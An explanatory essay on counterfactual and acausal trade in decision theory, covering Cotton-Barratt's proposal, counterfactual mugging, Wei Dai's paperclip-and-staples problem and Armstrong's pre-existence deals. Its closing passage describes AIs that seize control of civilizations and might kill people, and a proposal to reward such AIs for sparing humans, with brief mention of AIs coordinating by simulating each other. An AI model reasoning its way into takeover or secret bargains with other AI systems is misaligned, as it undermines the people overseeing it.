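# Counterfactual trade: cooperating with agents who would have existed or acted otherwise

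## What counterfactual trade is and where the idea comes from

Counterfactual trade is a proposed form of cooperation between people in different possible situations. You help someone in trouble because they would have helped you if your places had been swapped. People come close to the idea when they give a friend money or a weekend's work, expect nothing back, and explain that "they would have done the same for me". The helper is acting on how the friend would have behaved in a situation that never arose.

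Most people would call that loyalty or kindness. In March 2015 Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician by training, suggested that some of this behaviour also makes sense as trade, in which each party gives something up and gets something it cares about more. The idea belongs to decision theory, the study of how agents ought to choose, and is a special case of a stranger idea called acausal trade.

### Acausal trade

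In acausal trade, two agents who cannot affect or contact each other cooperate anyway, each acting on a prediction of what the other does. *Acausal trade*, a short entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about doing good effectively, calls this "speculative". The idea is older than Cotton-Barratt's proposal. The entry credits Joshua Fox and others with a March 2012 article on it in the wiki of LessWrong, a discussion site where users often discuss rationality and decision theory.

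The LessWrong article *Acausal Trade* traces the idea to the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players who cannot communicate each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so two players who reason this way both defect and end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Douglas Hofstadter thought that players who knew they were reasoning alike could do better, and illustrated the point with a game for twenty strangers. Any of them can ask for a billion dollars, but the money is paid only if exactly one person asks. If everyone reasons identically, a rule of always asking or never asking wins nothing. The best shared rule is for each player to ask with a probability of one in twenty, which gives the group about a 38 percent chance that somebody collects. Hofstadter called this sort of convergence "superrationality".

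Gary Drescher developed the idea for agents who are identical or similar. Such an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about the other's. If it cooperates, an agent that thinks the same way probably will too. Acausal trade extends this idea to agents that need not be alike, want the same things, or even know that the other exists. In the wiki's toy example, one agent mainly needs time and another mainly needs space. If the first has plenty of space but little time, it can do almost nothing for itself but a lot for the other. If the second is in the opposite situation, each can use what it has to advance the other's goal, and both benefit without ever communicating.

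No court or concern for reputation enforces such a bargain, so it depends on the agents' ability to predict each other. If an agent plans to take the benefit and then back out, a partner that predicts well enough will foresee this and give nothing. A partner must therefore be able to predict whether you will cooperate, so that it can reward you for it, and must be powerful enough to do something you value.

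Whether any of this is rational depends on how an agent should count the consequences of a choice. A causal reasoner counts only what its act brings about and holds everything else fixed. An updateless reasoner follows the policy that would have looked best before it learned which situation it is in. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates the difference with a Prisoner's Dilemma between two agents that use the same decision procedure. The causal reasoner asks what would happen if it defected while its opponent's move stayed the same, so it considers an outcome that two identical reasoners can never produce, in which one defects and the other cooperates. The updateless reasoner asks what would happen if the procedure itself chose to defect, sees that both sides would then defect, and cooperates.

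An acausal trader needs something like updateless reasoning, because a causal reasoner would see a favour that will never be repaid as just a gift.

Agents who accept all this still have to find someone to trade with. Each has to work out that the other exists, what it wants and how it will act, without having seen any trace of it. The wiki lists several ways they might do this: they might know each other's source code, know that they have similar minds, run simulations of each other, or reason in the abstract about what any capable agent with certain goals would do. All of these are demanding, though the wiki adds that they are easier for humans, who resemble one another and already guess at each other's thoughts. The number of possible agents is another problem, because for any agent that would reward a given favour, there may be another that would much prefer you to do the opposite.

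### Cotton-Barratt's post

Cotton-Barratt thought that these difficulties hold back most acausal trade, and proposed a way round some of them in a short LessWrong post of 9 March 2015, under the handle owencb. A comment in *All of owencb's Comments + Replies*, on the AI Alignment Forum, links the handle to him, because owencb signs it "(Owen)" and thanks a colleague for writing up a discussion with Owen Cotton-Barratt. Forethought's contributor page, *Owen Cotton-Barratt*, lists a doctorate in mathematics and a past post at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

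Cotton-Barratt described the proposal as "rough notes", expected at least part of it to have problems, and hoped that readers with more background in philosophy would take it further. The proposal also rests on the large assumption that acausal trade basically works. Cotton-Barratt doesn't argue for that assumption in the post, only that if it holds, ordinary people may be better placed to practise acausal trade than anyone had supposed.

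Readers did not take the idea much further. In a 2026 copy of the wiki's list of posts on acausal trade, Cotton-Barratt's post has 22 points and 19 comments, while the most popular, Andrew Critch's "Acausal normalcy" (2023), has 203 points. No later work appears to cite Cotton-Barratt's post by name. Most of the idea's implications therefore have to be worked out from a definition a few lines long.

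### The four people in the trade

The definition involves four agents in two scenarios. Agents A and B are in scenario X. Scenario Y contains A', who is very similar to A, and B', who is very similar to B. For A, Y is a salient counterfactual, meaning an alternative that comes readily to mind, and for B', X is one too. A and B' can then trade acausally if A cares about A' and B' cares about B.

Two neighbours, A and B, live on a street with an old water main. In scenario X, the main bursts outside B's house, flooding B's cellar while A's stays dry. In scenario Y, it bursts a few metres further along, so A' is flooded and B' stays dry.

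| Person | Scenario | Situation | Part in the trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | X | Dry | Helps B; cares about A' |
| B | X | Flooded | Gets help from A |
| A' | Y | Flooded | Gets help from B' |
| B' | Y | Dry | Helps A'; cares about B |

A's trading partner is B', though it is easy to mistake B for the partner because B is the person A actually helps. B gives A nothing in return and may not think about A at all. The return comes in the other scenario, where B' helps A'. If A doesn't care what happens to A', there is no trade, however reliable B' is.

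Only the two helpers, A and B', have to think of the other's scenario and care about somebody in it; B and A' just have to need help. Y doesn't have to mirror X exactly. B' only has to be able to do something for A', even if the favour and the circumstances are quite different.

### What salience adds

In general, an acausal trader has to search through an enormous range of possible partners. A does not, because A thinks of the alternative on seeing the flooded cellar next door, and the partner in it is a version of somebody A has known for years. A therefore has a fair idea of whether that person would bring a pump when a neighbour is in trouble.

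Salience also has to be mutual. From Y, the obvious alternative is that the main burst outside the other house, so A can expect B' to think of X about as readily as A thinks of Y. Without this, the arrangement fails, because someone who would never think of you has no reason to do anything for your sake, even if you can picture them in great detail.

Some scenarios are easier to imagine than others. When a swap of places is hard to imagine, each side is less confident that the other is imagining it, and Cotton-Barratt accepted that people would then want a larger benefit relative to what they give up before taking part. Cotton-Barratt also suggested that this could explain the golden rule and why people feel weaker obligations towards strangers.

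Salience gives A a partner and some idea of the partner's character, but it does not make the partner's conduct depend on A's. If B' will help A' no matter what sort of agent A is, A' will be just as well off if A does nothing. For helping to be part of a trade, there must be dependence, meaning that B' is more likely to help if A is the sort of agent who helps than if A is not.

### When helping pays

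An example with made-up numbers, which are not from the post, shows how much dependence the trade needs. Suppose that the helper loses c = 1 by helping and the person helped gains b = 5, since an evening spent carrying boxes is a small loss compared with a cellar full of ruined ones. Let w be the weight that A gives to A'. At w = 1, A cares about a benefit to A' as much as about an equal benefit to A, and at w = 0, A does not care about it at all.

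Now let p be the probability that B' helps A' if A is the sort of agent who helps, and q the probability that B' helps A' if A is not. Leave aside any affection A has for B. By A's own lights, being a helper is worth p × w × b − c, because A bears the cost for certain and A' receives the benefit with probability p. Not being a helper is worth q × w × b. Helping comes out ahead when

(p − q) × w × b > c.

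The difference p − q is the dependence, d, so the condition is

d × w × b > c.

With w = 1 and the values above, this means 5d > 1, so helping is worthwhile when dependence (d) is above 0.2.

Good neighbours can make poor trading partners, because A's helping benefits A' only to the extent that the conduct of B' varies with A's. Suppose B' is so kind that A' can count on help with probability 0.95 whatever A is like. Then d is zero, and A gets nothing for A' by helping. Suppose instead that B' would never help the counterpart of a shirker, but would help the counterpart of a helper with probability 0.3. The chance of help is far lower, but d is 0.3 and the left side of the inequality is 1.5, well above the cost.

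The weight w matters just as much as dependence. If A cares half as much about A' as about A, the threshold doubles to 0.4. At w = 0.2, A only breaks even with complete dependence, and below that the trade is not worthwhile however reliable the partner is. Doubt about whether anything in scenario Y is real has the same effect as a lower w, because it makes A value a benefit there less. B' faces the same calculation, with a different weight for B and a different estimate of dependence, and the trade works only if both A and B' find it worthwhile. If B' can see that helping is not worthwhile, a well-informed A will expect no help for A' and will not offer any to B.

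If A also feels ordinary affection for B and gives B's welfare a weight of v, helping B is worth an extra v × b to A. With these numbers, any v above 0.2 is enough for A to help without a trade. So a person who helps a neighbour may not be trading with anybody, even if they mention what the neighbour would have done.

The trade's appeal is easier to see from the updateless view. The week before the main bursts, the two houses are equally likely to flood. If both neighbours follow a policy of helping, each has an even chance of losing 1 and an even chance of gaining 5, for an average gain of 2. An agreement signed that week would have been ordinary mutual insurance, but the neighbours signed nothing. Once the water is in B's cellar, a causal reasoner in A's position sees a loss of 1 and no gain to offset it, while an updateless reasoner still follows the policy that looked best the week before.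 The average gain of 2 assumes that the neighbours' policies always match, which is a dependence of 1.

### Moral trade is a different thing

The philosopher Toby Ord introduced a similar-sounding notion the same year in *Moral Trade* (Ord 2015), and thanked Cotton-Barratt for comments on the paper. He defines moral trade as trade "made possible by differences in the parties' moral views". In his first example, Victoria is a vegetarian who worries about animal suffering, and Paul eats meat but gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty. They agree that Paul will become a vegetarian if Victoria gives 1 percent of her income to fight poverty. Each thinks the deal makes the world better. They check in once a year, and either can end the deal at any time.

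Victoria and Paul make an actual exchange, in which both exist, they talk, and each can stop if the other does. In a counterfactual trade the partners never meet, and neither can check on the other or withdraw in protest. Victoria and Paul also gain because they disagree about what matters, whereas the two neighbours could gain even if their moral views were identical, because a little effort from someone with a dry cellar helps someone with a wet one a great deal.

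Ord's account does include a counterfactual, which may add to the confusion. Each party judges whether a deal is an improvement by comparing it with what would happen without one. Victoria, for example, has to believe that Paul would otherwise have gone on eating meat. But that alternative is only a baseline, and nobody in it is a party to the agreement.

### Why anyone would take part

Cotton-Barratt gives two reasons for engaging in counterfactual trade. The first is that A may simply care about the people in the other scenario. This is more plausible if A believes in a large multiverse, a reality containing many worlds besides the one we can observe. Some of those worlds would contain people very like A, in situations A can only imagine, so A' and B' would be real people somewhere. Nobody can work out which such worlds exist, how common they are, or who in them is thinking about us. But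 a salient counterfactual picks out a small part of the multiverse that A cares about and can reason about, and whose inhabitants can reason about A in a similar way.

On this view, imagining something is a way of picking out something that exists. A must hold a fairly bold belief about the size of reality, and must also care about near-copies who will never know that A cares.

The other reason requires fewer assumptions about the universe. An ideal reasoner might work out the best policy towards everyone whose choices are linked to its own, but people lack the time and intelligence for that, so they need rules they can apply. Cotton-Barratt suggests that acting as though you were trading with an imagined counterpart may come closer to the ideal than other rules that are just as easy to follow. The returns then come from actual people who follow the same rule. A helps B with the cellar as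 if trading with B', and when A has a flood or a broken leg some other year, people who think the same way help A.

For someone who believes in a multiverse, the weight w measures real concern for a real A'. For someone following a rule of thumb, it is closer to an adjustable setting, and the right value is whichever leaves the people who use the rule better off. Cotton-Barratt did not compare how people fare under this rule and under rivals such as "help your friends" or "return favours", so whether it beats them remains open. Under the post, one commenter asked for a fuller explanation of the rule-of-thumb reason, and another could not see how anyone trades with a figment of their own imagination.

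## Can someone who is not actual give anything in return?

A and B' can trade only if B' exists in some sense that matters, B' treats A' differently depending on what sort of agent A is, and A gains something as a result. One reader of Cotton-Barratt's post began with the first condition, whether the other party exists, which people take for granted in an ordinary sale.

### Is there anybody to trade with?

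The LessWrong user Lumifer could not see how anyone can trade with a figment of their own imagination. Lumifer argued that "counterfactual" means made up, so scenario Y and everyone in it exist only in A's head. Cotton-Barratt, replying as owencb, repeated the post's two reasons, the multiverse and the rule of thumb of acting as though B' were there. Lumifer accepted neither. Anyone who believes in other branches of reality, Lumifer replied, already believes that the people in them exist, so those people are not counterfactual. Lumifer also objected that a game inside your own mind has nothing to do with trade.

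Another user, evand, gave the example of someone who helps a friend without hope of repayment. Lumifer replied that such a person is a real friend and that the help is altruism. Saying that the friend would have done the same adds nothing, because the helper could just as easily say "He probably wouldn't do that for me, but I don't care".

Bobertron, a third user, thought that Lumifer had confused the real friend you help with the imaginary friend who helps you when you are in trouble. If you do get into trouble one day, your real friend will be similar enough to the imaginary one to help you. The better you know your friend, the more likely this is. Bobertron admitted that the idea was "a bit silly" but thought it was coherent, and perhaps just a geeky description of how people often think.

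This gives the helper a real return, but it also turns the trade into ordinary reciprocity. A pumps out B's cellar in March, B does A's shopping in October when A has a broken leg, and both are better off. The imagined B' is only A's way of forecasting what B will do. The argument also has a gap, because A gains nothing by helping in March if B is kind enough to do the shopping anyway. A gains only if B would hold a refusal against A, which is simple reciprocity.

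If B is emigrating next week, A can't expect the return Bobertron describes, because B won't be there in October. But A has as much reason as before to make a counterfactual trade. The helper in evand's example knew they were in this position. So of the two defences, only evand's is a defence of counterfactual trade, and it leaves Lumifer's question unanswered.

In *Being John Rawls*, a short story by the blogger Scott Alexander, a rich banker makes this objection. The founder of a charity proposes to give only to poor people who would give to the donors if their places were swapped. The banker accepts that these people would help him, but says he owes them nothing because they haven't actually done so. The founder answers that we judge a would-be murderer whose gun jams as harshly as a successful one, so it is foolish to credit a benefactor for the luck of having had the chance to help.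 That is a fair point about character, but a trade also requires the banker to gain something. He could agree that these people are as good as any benefactor and still point out that he has received nothing from them.

Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting later as kokotajlod, argued that if B' exists in another universe, this is ordinary acausal trade rather than counterfactual trade. If B' does not exist, he argued, the whole idea depends on Cotton-Barratt's second reason, the rule of thumb. He wanted to hear more about that reason, but nobody in the thread replied.

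The first half of the dilemma is a limited objection. Cotton-Barratt had always called counterfactual trade a form of acausal trade, and "counterfactual" can describe how A finds B', by imagining a swap, even if B' exists. The dilemma as a whole is harder to answer. In a multiverse, the partner who returns the favour is real. Under the rule of thumb, real people also return it, and B' is an aid to thinking. Either way, A receives nothing from anyone who does not exist. Someone who is not actual could give something in return only if a benefit that never happens can count as a gain.

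### Paying for a coin that landed the other way

Vladimir Nesov raised this question in *Counterfactual Mugging*, a March 2009 LessWrong post. Omega, an honest being that reliably predicts people's choices, tells you that it tossed a fair coin. The coin landed tails, so Omega asks you for $100. If it had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if you would have paid the $100 on tails.

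Before the toss, the expected value in dollars of a policy of paying is

-100 × 0.5 + 10,000 × 0.5 = 4,950,

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. If you had known about the game in advance, you could have bound yourself to pay, for instance by contracting to lose $1,000 to a third party if you refused. But you first hear of it after the coin has landed, when paying can only make you $100 poorer.

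Nesov added a postscript that rules out the obvious ways the $10,000 could be real. The coin is deterministic. Even if every possible outcome happens in some branch of reality, as in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum physics, the coin lands tails in nearly all branches, and you do not care about the rest. Omega will never come back. So no near-copy of you collects the money elsewhere and nobody makes it up to you later, which leaves the benefit purely counterfactual. Cotton-Barratt suggested these same two sources of return to Lumifer six years later.

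In the four-agent definition, tails is scenario X and heads is scenario Y. You are A, the version of you who sees heads is A', and Omega is both B and B'. The mugging differs from the flooded cellars in two ways. First, Omega's reliability enforces the deal, because A' gets the money if and only if you would pay on tails, whereas a neighbour's conduct may hardly depend on A's. Second, only your own counterpart gains, so refusing Omega leaves nobody in need, whereas a neighbour who refuses to help leaves B standing in dirty water.

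With complete dependence (d = 1), a cost of 100 and a benefit of 10,000, you meet the condition for helping, d × w × b > c, when w > 0.01. So you should pay if you give the self who saw heads more than 1 percent of the concern you have for yourself. Refusing makes sense only if what would have happened on heads counts for almost nothing once you have seen tails.

Wolfgang Schwarz objects to functional decision theory, a close relative of updateless choice, partly because of what it advises people who are already being blackmailed. He calls such recommendations "insane", arguing that outcomes that are no longer possible are irrelevant to the choice you face.

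One commenter under Nesov's post defended paying by imagining that the coin had landed heads. Omega tells you that it would have given you $10,000, but it simulated you on tails and saw you refuse. You would then wish you were the sort of person who pays, which requires paying when the coin lands tails. But someone who saw tails can just as sincerely wish to be the sort of person who refuses, so the argument works only on a reader who already gives some weight to both outcomes.

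Other commenters asked about a rival predictor, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to people who would have refused Omega. With the dollar amounts Nesov used, paying is still the better policy unless the chance of meeting No-mega instead of Omega exceeds about 33 percent. In the story you have met Omega and have no reason to expect No-mega, so No-mega doesn't matter much. It would matter more to a trader who has to guess what kinds of partner exist.

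The problem doesn't need a superhuman predictor. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes an equivalent game in which Alice draws a card, High or Low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then estimates the probability that it is High, and Alice loses the square of that probability in dollars. She loses nothing by showing a Low card. But if that is her policy, Bob knows that a hidden card is High, so she loses a dollar whenever she draws one, for an average loss of 50 cents. If she never shows her card, Bob says one half every time and she loses only 25 cents. An Alice who hides a Low card therefore gives up 25 cents for the sake of an Alice who drew High.

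A commenter in *Applying the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma to Logical Uncertainty* expected the card game version to meet fewer objections, since playing poker well takes the same kind of reasoning. The reply was that in a single game Alice has no real reason to hide a Low card unless Bob is a very good predictor. Real poker players usually play many hands, so a player who hides a good card can expect to win actual money later. The card game makes Nesov's problem look less contrived, but much of the game's intuitive appeal may come from that repetition.

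### A version in which the payer always gains

LessWrong users Chris Leong and Cousin_it independently proposed a symmetric version, the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma. Omega now asks you for $100 whichever way the coin lands. It then gives you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid had the coin landed the other way. There are four possible policies.

| Policy | Result on heads | Result on tails | Average |
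|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on both | 9,900 | 9,900 | 9,900 |
| Pay only on heads | −100 | 10,000 | 4,950 |
| Pay only on tails | 10,000 | −100 | 4,950 |
| Refuse on both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Whichever way the coin lands, refusing saves you $100, regardless of what you would have done on the other side. But if you would refuse on both sides, you end up with nothing, while someone who would pay on both ends up with $9,900 either way. The payer is therefore better off in the actual outcome, not just on average across both possible outcomes. Leong concluded that we should evaluate whole policies, which cover what to do on heads and on tails, instead of individual acts.

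A critic objected that you can pay in this game without caring about a counterfactual self. The way the coin lands has almost no effect on how you reason, so whatever you choose on heads, you would almost certainly have chosen on tails. Paying therefore makes it nearly certain that Omega will pay the actual you. A commenter on *Applying the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma to Logical Uncertainty* similarly argued that evidential reasoners, who treat their own choices as evidence about whatever is correlated with them, also collect $9,900 if the correlation is strong enough. So you can pay in the symmetric game and refuse in the original mugging without contradicting yourself.

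Leong accepted much of this and proposed that Omega ask for $200 on tails but $100 on heads. Consistency alone would no longer guarantee that someone who pays on heads would also pay on tails, so you would have to think about the policy as a whole. This repair looks weak, because hardly anyone who would pay $100 for a prize of $10,000 would refuse to pay $200. Asking for $9,000 on tails would separate the two choices better, and a consistent payer would still come out $1,000 ahead on tails.

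But even then the payer gains whichever way the coin lands, while in the mugging the person who sees tails only loses. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) helps to explain why this matters. To act as you would ideally have committed yourself to act, you must choose a decision rule instead of a single decision, and stop conditioning on what you have observed. Suppose a reasoner in the symmetric game chooses a rule but still conditions on the coin. After seeing heads, it prefers the rule of paying only on tails, which would earn it $10,000. After seeing tails, it prefers to pay only on heads. It therefore refuses in both cases, Omega predicts this, and the reasoner gets nothing.

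The symmetric game gives you a reason to set aside what you have seen, but that reason is money you can spend. In the mugging there is no such money, and the dispute is over whether to set aside the fact that the coin landed tails.

Counterfactual trade resembles the mugging more than the symmetric game, because A gives up an evening in scenario X and gets nothing there, whatever B' does in scenario Y. Anyone who pays Omega only when they are certain to come out ahead will also refuse to help B bail out the cellar.

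### Why would the partner keep to the deal?

Someone who accepts that a counterfactual gain is worth giving something up for must still ask whether the partner would deliver it. In the mugging, Omega's honesty and foresight guarantee that it would. Neighbours have no such guarantee, and Kokotajlo doubted that they could trade without one, arguing that all trade seems to depend on enforcement. Two AIs might enforce an agreement by simulating each other and seeing that each had modified itself to uphold it, but a human probably could not.

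Game theorists have studied this sort of checking in open-source games, where each player submits a program that can read the other players' programs before it acts. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) explains that in such games, a commitment to cooperate if and only if you can verify that the other player will cooperate is a well-defined strategy. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) notes that ordinary one-shot games do not allow credible commitments of this kind.

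A program could even check a counterfactual partner. If B is a program, B' is the same program with different inputs, so A can learn how B' would act by reading the actual B's code. In practice this is hard. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's source code, but analysing it proved so fragile that the top finishers ignored it. A later tournament gave the programs a safe way to simulate their opponents instead.

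People can't read each other's code, but they may not need to. Without courts or repeat dealings, enforcement can only mean that B' would refuse to help A' if A were not a helper, and dependence measures how far that is true. Suppose that B' helps only if A seems to be a helper, and is right with probability r. Then p = r and q = 1 − r, so d = 2r − 1. The two neighbours needed a d above 0.2, so r must be above 0.6. Someone who has lived next door for years could plausibly judge character that well.

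Whether neighbours make their help conditional at all is less clear. If only a share s of them do, and the rest always help or never help, dependence falls to s × (2r − 1). For A to gain, r then has to be above 0.7 when half of them do, and above 0.9 when a quarter do. When one in five do, A only breaks even, even if they judge character perfectly (r = 1). Kokotajlo's doubt is therefore stronger when applied to people's motives than to their ability to predict.

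*“Counterfactual mugging” a.k.a. “charity”* (2018) quotes Alexander's version of the mugging, in which the partner's motive has to be taken on trust. A poor person tells a rich one that God decided which of them would be rich, and that before this decision the poor person had resolved to be generous if rich, but only to someone who would have done the same. This is counterfactual trade between two people. Alexander questions whether the poor person can predict the rich person's thoughts, and whether they made the resolution before they knew they were poor. Someone who needs money has an obvious reason to invent such a resolution afterwards.

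The charity in *Being John Rawls* gets around this with a drug. Applicants dream a whole life in which they are rich and somebody asks them for a donation, and a psychologist records whether they give. In the dream they may not know that the charity exists, so they can't pass by pretending to be generous. A donor would learn from this what the applicant's rich counterpart would do, but not what the counterpart's choice depends on. An applicant who would give to anybody passes, but a donor loses nothing by turning that applicant away, because the counterpart would have helped even people who refuse to give.

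The mugging also avoids the problem of coordinating two separate people. A commenter in *Who's afraid of acausal trades* points out that one person is already mostly coordinated across different times and possible situations, and that updateless choice is a good way to exploit this. It doesn't help establish coordination between agents who had not been thinking about each other. The person who sees heads and the person who sees tails share a character, so a decision to pay can cover both. But A and B' are different people, so A can't make B' reward helpers just by deciding to be a helper.

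## Partners who were never created

The two neighbours find their partners through familiarity, but the reasoning behind counterfactual mugging doesn't seem to depend on familiarity. If you should pay Omega because of what would have happened on heads, perhaps you should also do favours for agents with completely different aims who would have existed, or been in charge, instead of you.

### Paperclips and staples

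In *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*, Wei Dai (2012) imagined that you wake up as a paperclip maximizer, an agent whose only aim is to have as many paperclips as possible. Omega tells you that it calculated the millionth digit of pi and, because the digit is odd, put you in control of a universe that can produce far more staples than paperclips. If the digit had been even, Omega would have put a staples maximizer in control of a universe that can produce far more paperclips than staples. You check the digit and find that it is odd.

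| Millionth digit | In control | If the winner keeps control | If the winner hands it over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd | Paperclip maximizer | 10¹⁰ paperclips | 10²⁰ staples |
| Even | Staples maximizer | 10¹⁰ staples | 10²⁰ paperclips |

A staples maximizer then asks you to hand over the universe. It argues that before you knew the digit, you would have wanted a deal in which the winner gave control to the loser. Keeping whatever you win gives you a 50% chance of 10¹⁰ paperclips, or 5 × 10⁹ on average. The deal gives you a 50% chance of 10²⁰, or 5 × 10¹⁹ on average, which is ten billion times as many. The calculation is the same for the staples maximizer, so you would both have agreed. But you now know that the digit is odd, so if you hand over the universe, you lose 10¹⁰ paperclips and get none in return.

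In the four-agent definition, the staples maximizer making the request is B. Your trading partner is B', the staples maximizer that would have won on an even digit. If B' would hand over its universe exactly when you would hand over yours, dependence is complete, and you meet the condition d × w × b > c whenever w is above 10⁻¹⁰. You should then refuse only if paperclips in the even-digit universe matter to you less than a ten-billionth as much as paperclips in yours. But that universe could never have existed, because the millionth digit of pi could never have been even, so even an agent that cares about nothing but paperclips might not give the paperclips there that much weight.

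Wei Dai saw problems with either answer. If the staples maximizer is right, you should honour deals you would have made without knowing facts you do know. This principle has no clear limit, since you might also have made a deal before you knew that 1 + 1 = 2. If the staples maximizer is wrong, perhaps you should refuse the exchange even before you know the digit, when it looks like a very good bet. Wei Dai compared this to two people building an AI together who have to decide how much weight it will give each person's goals. They can fix the weights now, or let the AI set them later, when it knows what it can achieve for each of them.

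Nesov, who devised the counterfactual mugging, changed his mind about the problem several times. His first answer was to "take the whole pie". Coordinating agents can use anything they both know, and both maximizers can calculate the digit, so both know that only the odd-digit universe is possible. The staples maximizer has nothing to offer in that universe. Wei Dai replied by adding an earlier choice, in which Omega explains the set-up before you can calculate the digit and offers to replace you with an agent that will later hand over control. Accepting seems right at that point, so an agent that would take the whole pie has reason to turn itself into one that would not.

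Nesov then admitted he was confused. Before you calculate the digit, you can expect 5 × 10¹⁹ paperclips from the deal. Afterwards you can have 10¹⁰ if you won and none if you lost. Learning the digit therefore makes you worse off whatever it turns out to be, and Nesov thought there should be some way to still get the larger amount. He briefly went back to refusing the deal, arguing that winners have a reason to be generous only while they don't know they have won. He then withdrew that position too, and Wei Dai admitted he was just as unsure.

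### A coin toss and a digit of pi

One commenter under Wei Dai's post explained why the digit is harder to deal with than a coin. Seeing how a coin landed can tell you which of two situations you are in without telling you that the other doesn't exist, while calculating a digit tells you that the other situation was never possible. So someone could, without contradiction, give equal weight to both sides of a coin and none to an even digit.

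Omega's prediction is also harder to define than it is with a coin, where Omega only has to imagine a different toss. Here it has to work out what you would do after checking the digit and finding it even. But if the digit is odd, a correct check will show that it is odd, as a commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) pointed out.

Another commenter suggested a fix based on proof length. Anything follows from a false premise, so if the digit is odd, one can prove both "if the digit is even, the agent pays" and "if the digit is even, the agent refuses". Omega could go by whichever has the shorter proof. This gives a sensible answer when the agent's behaviour is much easier to work out than the digit, but not for 1 + 1 = 2, which is so easy to prove that the agent's behaviour hardly matters. The fix may partly answer Wei Dai's worry about how far to go, though it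 makes the right choice depend on how hard the calculation is.

The post itself gives the best argument for treating the digit like a coin. An AI has to write a program that will face the mugging, with a digit of pi in place of the coin. The AI can't calculate the digit, but the program will be able to. Making the program pay amounts to taking a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. Any AI that considers odd and even equally likely would take that bet. But then the program has to pay even when it finds the digit's being even as obvious as 2 + 2 = 4.

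Some commenters asked whether ordinary chance had determined which digit Omega used. Cooperating makes sense if Omega tossed a coin to decide which digit of pi to use, because the result really could have gone the other way. But if Omega searched for an odd digit, the paperclip maximizer was never at risk of losing. Others imagined a vast number of similar games in parallel universes, with the roles reversed in about half of them. A paperclip maximizer that hands over its universe could then expect real staples maximizers elsewhere to make paperclips.

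Nesov objected that an argument of this sort changes the problem, because the maximizer would be coordinating with players in other games instead of with the opponent it was given. He seems to be right. Handing over the universe is ordinary acausal trade if real partners exist elsewhere, but otherwise it is a sacrifice for a universe that arithmetic rules out.

### Insurance that arrives too late

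A pre-existence deal extends the staples maximizer's offer to a hypothetical agreement among all possible agents, made as if none yet knew which of them would exist. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, considered such deals in *Acausal Trade*, a 2017 series of LessWrong posts.

Armstrong imagined a disembodied soul for each possible set of aims. These "waiting souls" negotiate before the universe begins, behind a veil of ignorance, which means they choose rules as if they did not know which agent they will be. If they gave every set of aims equal weight, an agent with almost no chance of existing would count as much as one that was certain to exist. Armstrong thought they would do better to consider each agent's probability of existing. He contrasted them with "existing souls", whose aims count only if they exist at some point. If two existing souls could never both exist, neither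 has any reason to help the other.

His case against pre-existence deals starts from the reason for giving up causal reasoning, which is that it loses money. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts a large prize in a box only if it expects you to leave a smaller prize beside it untouched. A causal reasoner takes both the box and the smaller prize, and finds the box empty. If it could see such a problem coming, it would change how it reasons, because the change would earn it more.

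The same is true of the counterfactual mugging if you think about it before the toss. If you first hear of it afterwards, Armstrong saw no profit in paying and no reason to undo your good luck. He compared this to working out 17 × 19. You may be briefly unsure of the answer, but it is better to finish the calculation and get 323 than to bind yourself to a deal you would have made while unsure.

Although you can commit early to paying a mugger, you can't commit to anything before you exist. Suppose Omega tells you there was an even chance that somebody with radically different and stupid values would have been born instead of you. Armstrong writes, "Never-existence insurance always arrives too late." By the time you can agree to anything, you already exist with your own values, so you never stand to gain from serving the other person's.

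Armstrong allowed some exceptions. Joining may be worthwhile if a large network of agents enforces the deal. It may also be worthwhile if you could be a simulation run to let possible agents negotiate before they exist, because such a simulation does gain by agreeing. If there are real worlds in which you never existed, and you care what happens in them, you have a reason to trade with their inhabitants. He called that classical acausal trade, since he saw no difference in principle between another world and a part of our own that we can't affect.

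An updateless reasoner would reply that the agents don't have to sign an agreement. While discussing Wei Dai's problem, Nesov pointed out that agents can settle on a common policy by reasoning from what they all know now, without needing an earlier moment at which they could have made a promise. So it doesn't matter that the insurance comes late, and Armstrong's objection has to rest on profit alone. But he counts profit only from the moment an agent exists, whereas an updateless reasoner counts it across everyone who might have existed, which can make the deal very profitable.

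Armstrong added that an agent who refused the deal would never have a reason to change its mind. That is true, but it is also true of an updateless agent who accepted the deal.

A similar disagreement came up in the comments on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024), by David Matolcsi. Anthony DiGiovanni cared only about the real world and saw no independent reason to stick to a policy just because an earlier self would have chosen it. Wei Dai was puzzled about why, if only one world is real, your earlier self would ever want to overrule your later self, who knows more about which world that is. DiGiovanni answered that the two selves have different incentives. Wei Dai, who originated updateless decision theory, no longer fully endorsed it by then, but still thought it better than any other specific approach.

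Even an updateless reasoner has more reason to doubt a pre-existence deal than to doubt the mugging. The odds of the mugging's fair coin are known, but nobody knows the odds that each possible agent would exist, and agents who start from different odds will disagree about what the deal requires. Armstrong listed this among the deal's problems. Some agents also have nothing to trade because they want opposite things. If one wants paperclips and hates staples, and another wants the reverse, any favour to one harms the other equally.

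### Could surviving civilizations pay for the others?

Ordinary insurance also has to be agreed before the outcome is known. *Should we make grand deals about post AGI outcomes* gives the example of a house that might be struck by lightning. The owner and an insurer can both gain from a deal before the lightning strikes, but not afterwards. Similarly, while the United States and China don't know which of them advanced AI will make more powerful, both could prefer agreeing to share power over taking a gamble. The expected gain from a deal shrinks as the outcome becomes clearer. One commenter replied that some agents might not need to agree in advance, since they could think it through later and then pay those whose houses had burned down.

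Matolcsi's post led to a long argument about whether civilizations could do this for each other. Some civilizations may build an advanced AI that shares their aims, while others may lose control to an AI that doesn't and that might kill them. Matolcsi proposed that civilizations that keep control should reward AIs of the kind that took over elsewhere, if those AIs would spare the people in their power. He suggested giving ten planets for every planet spared.

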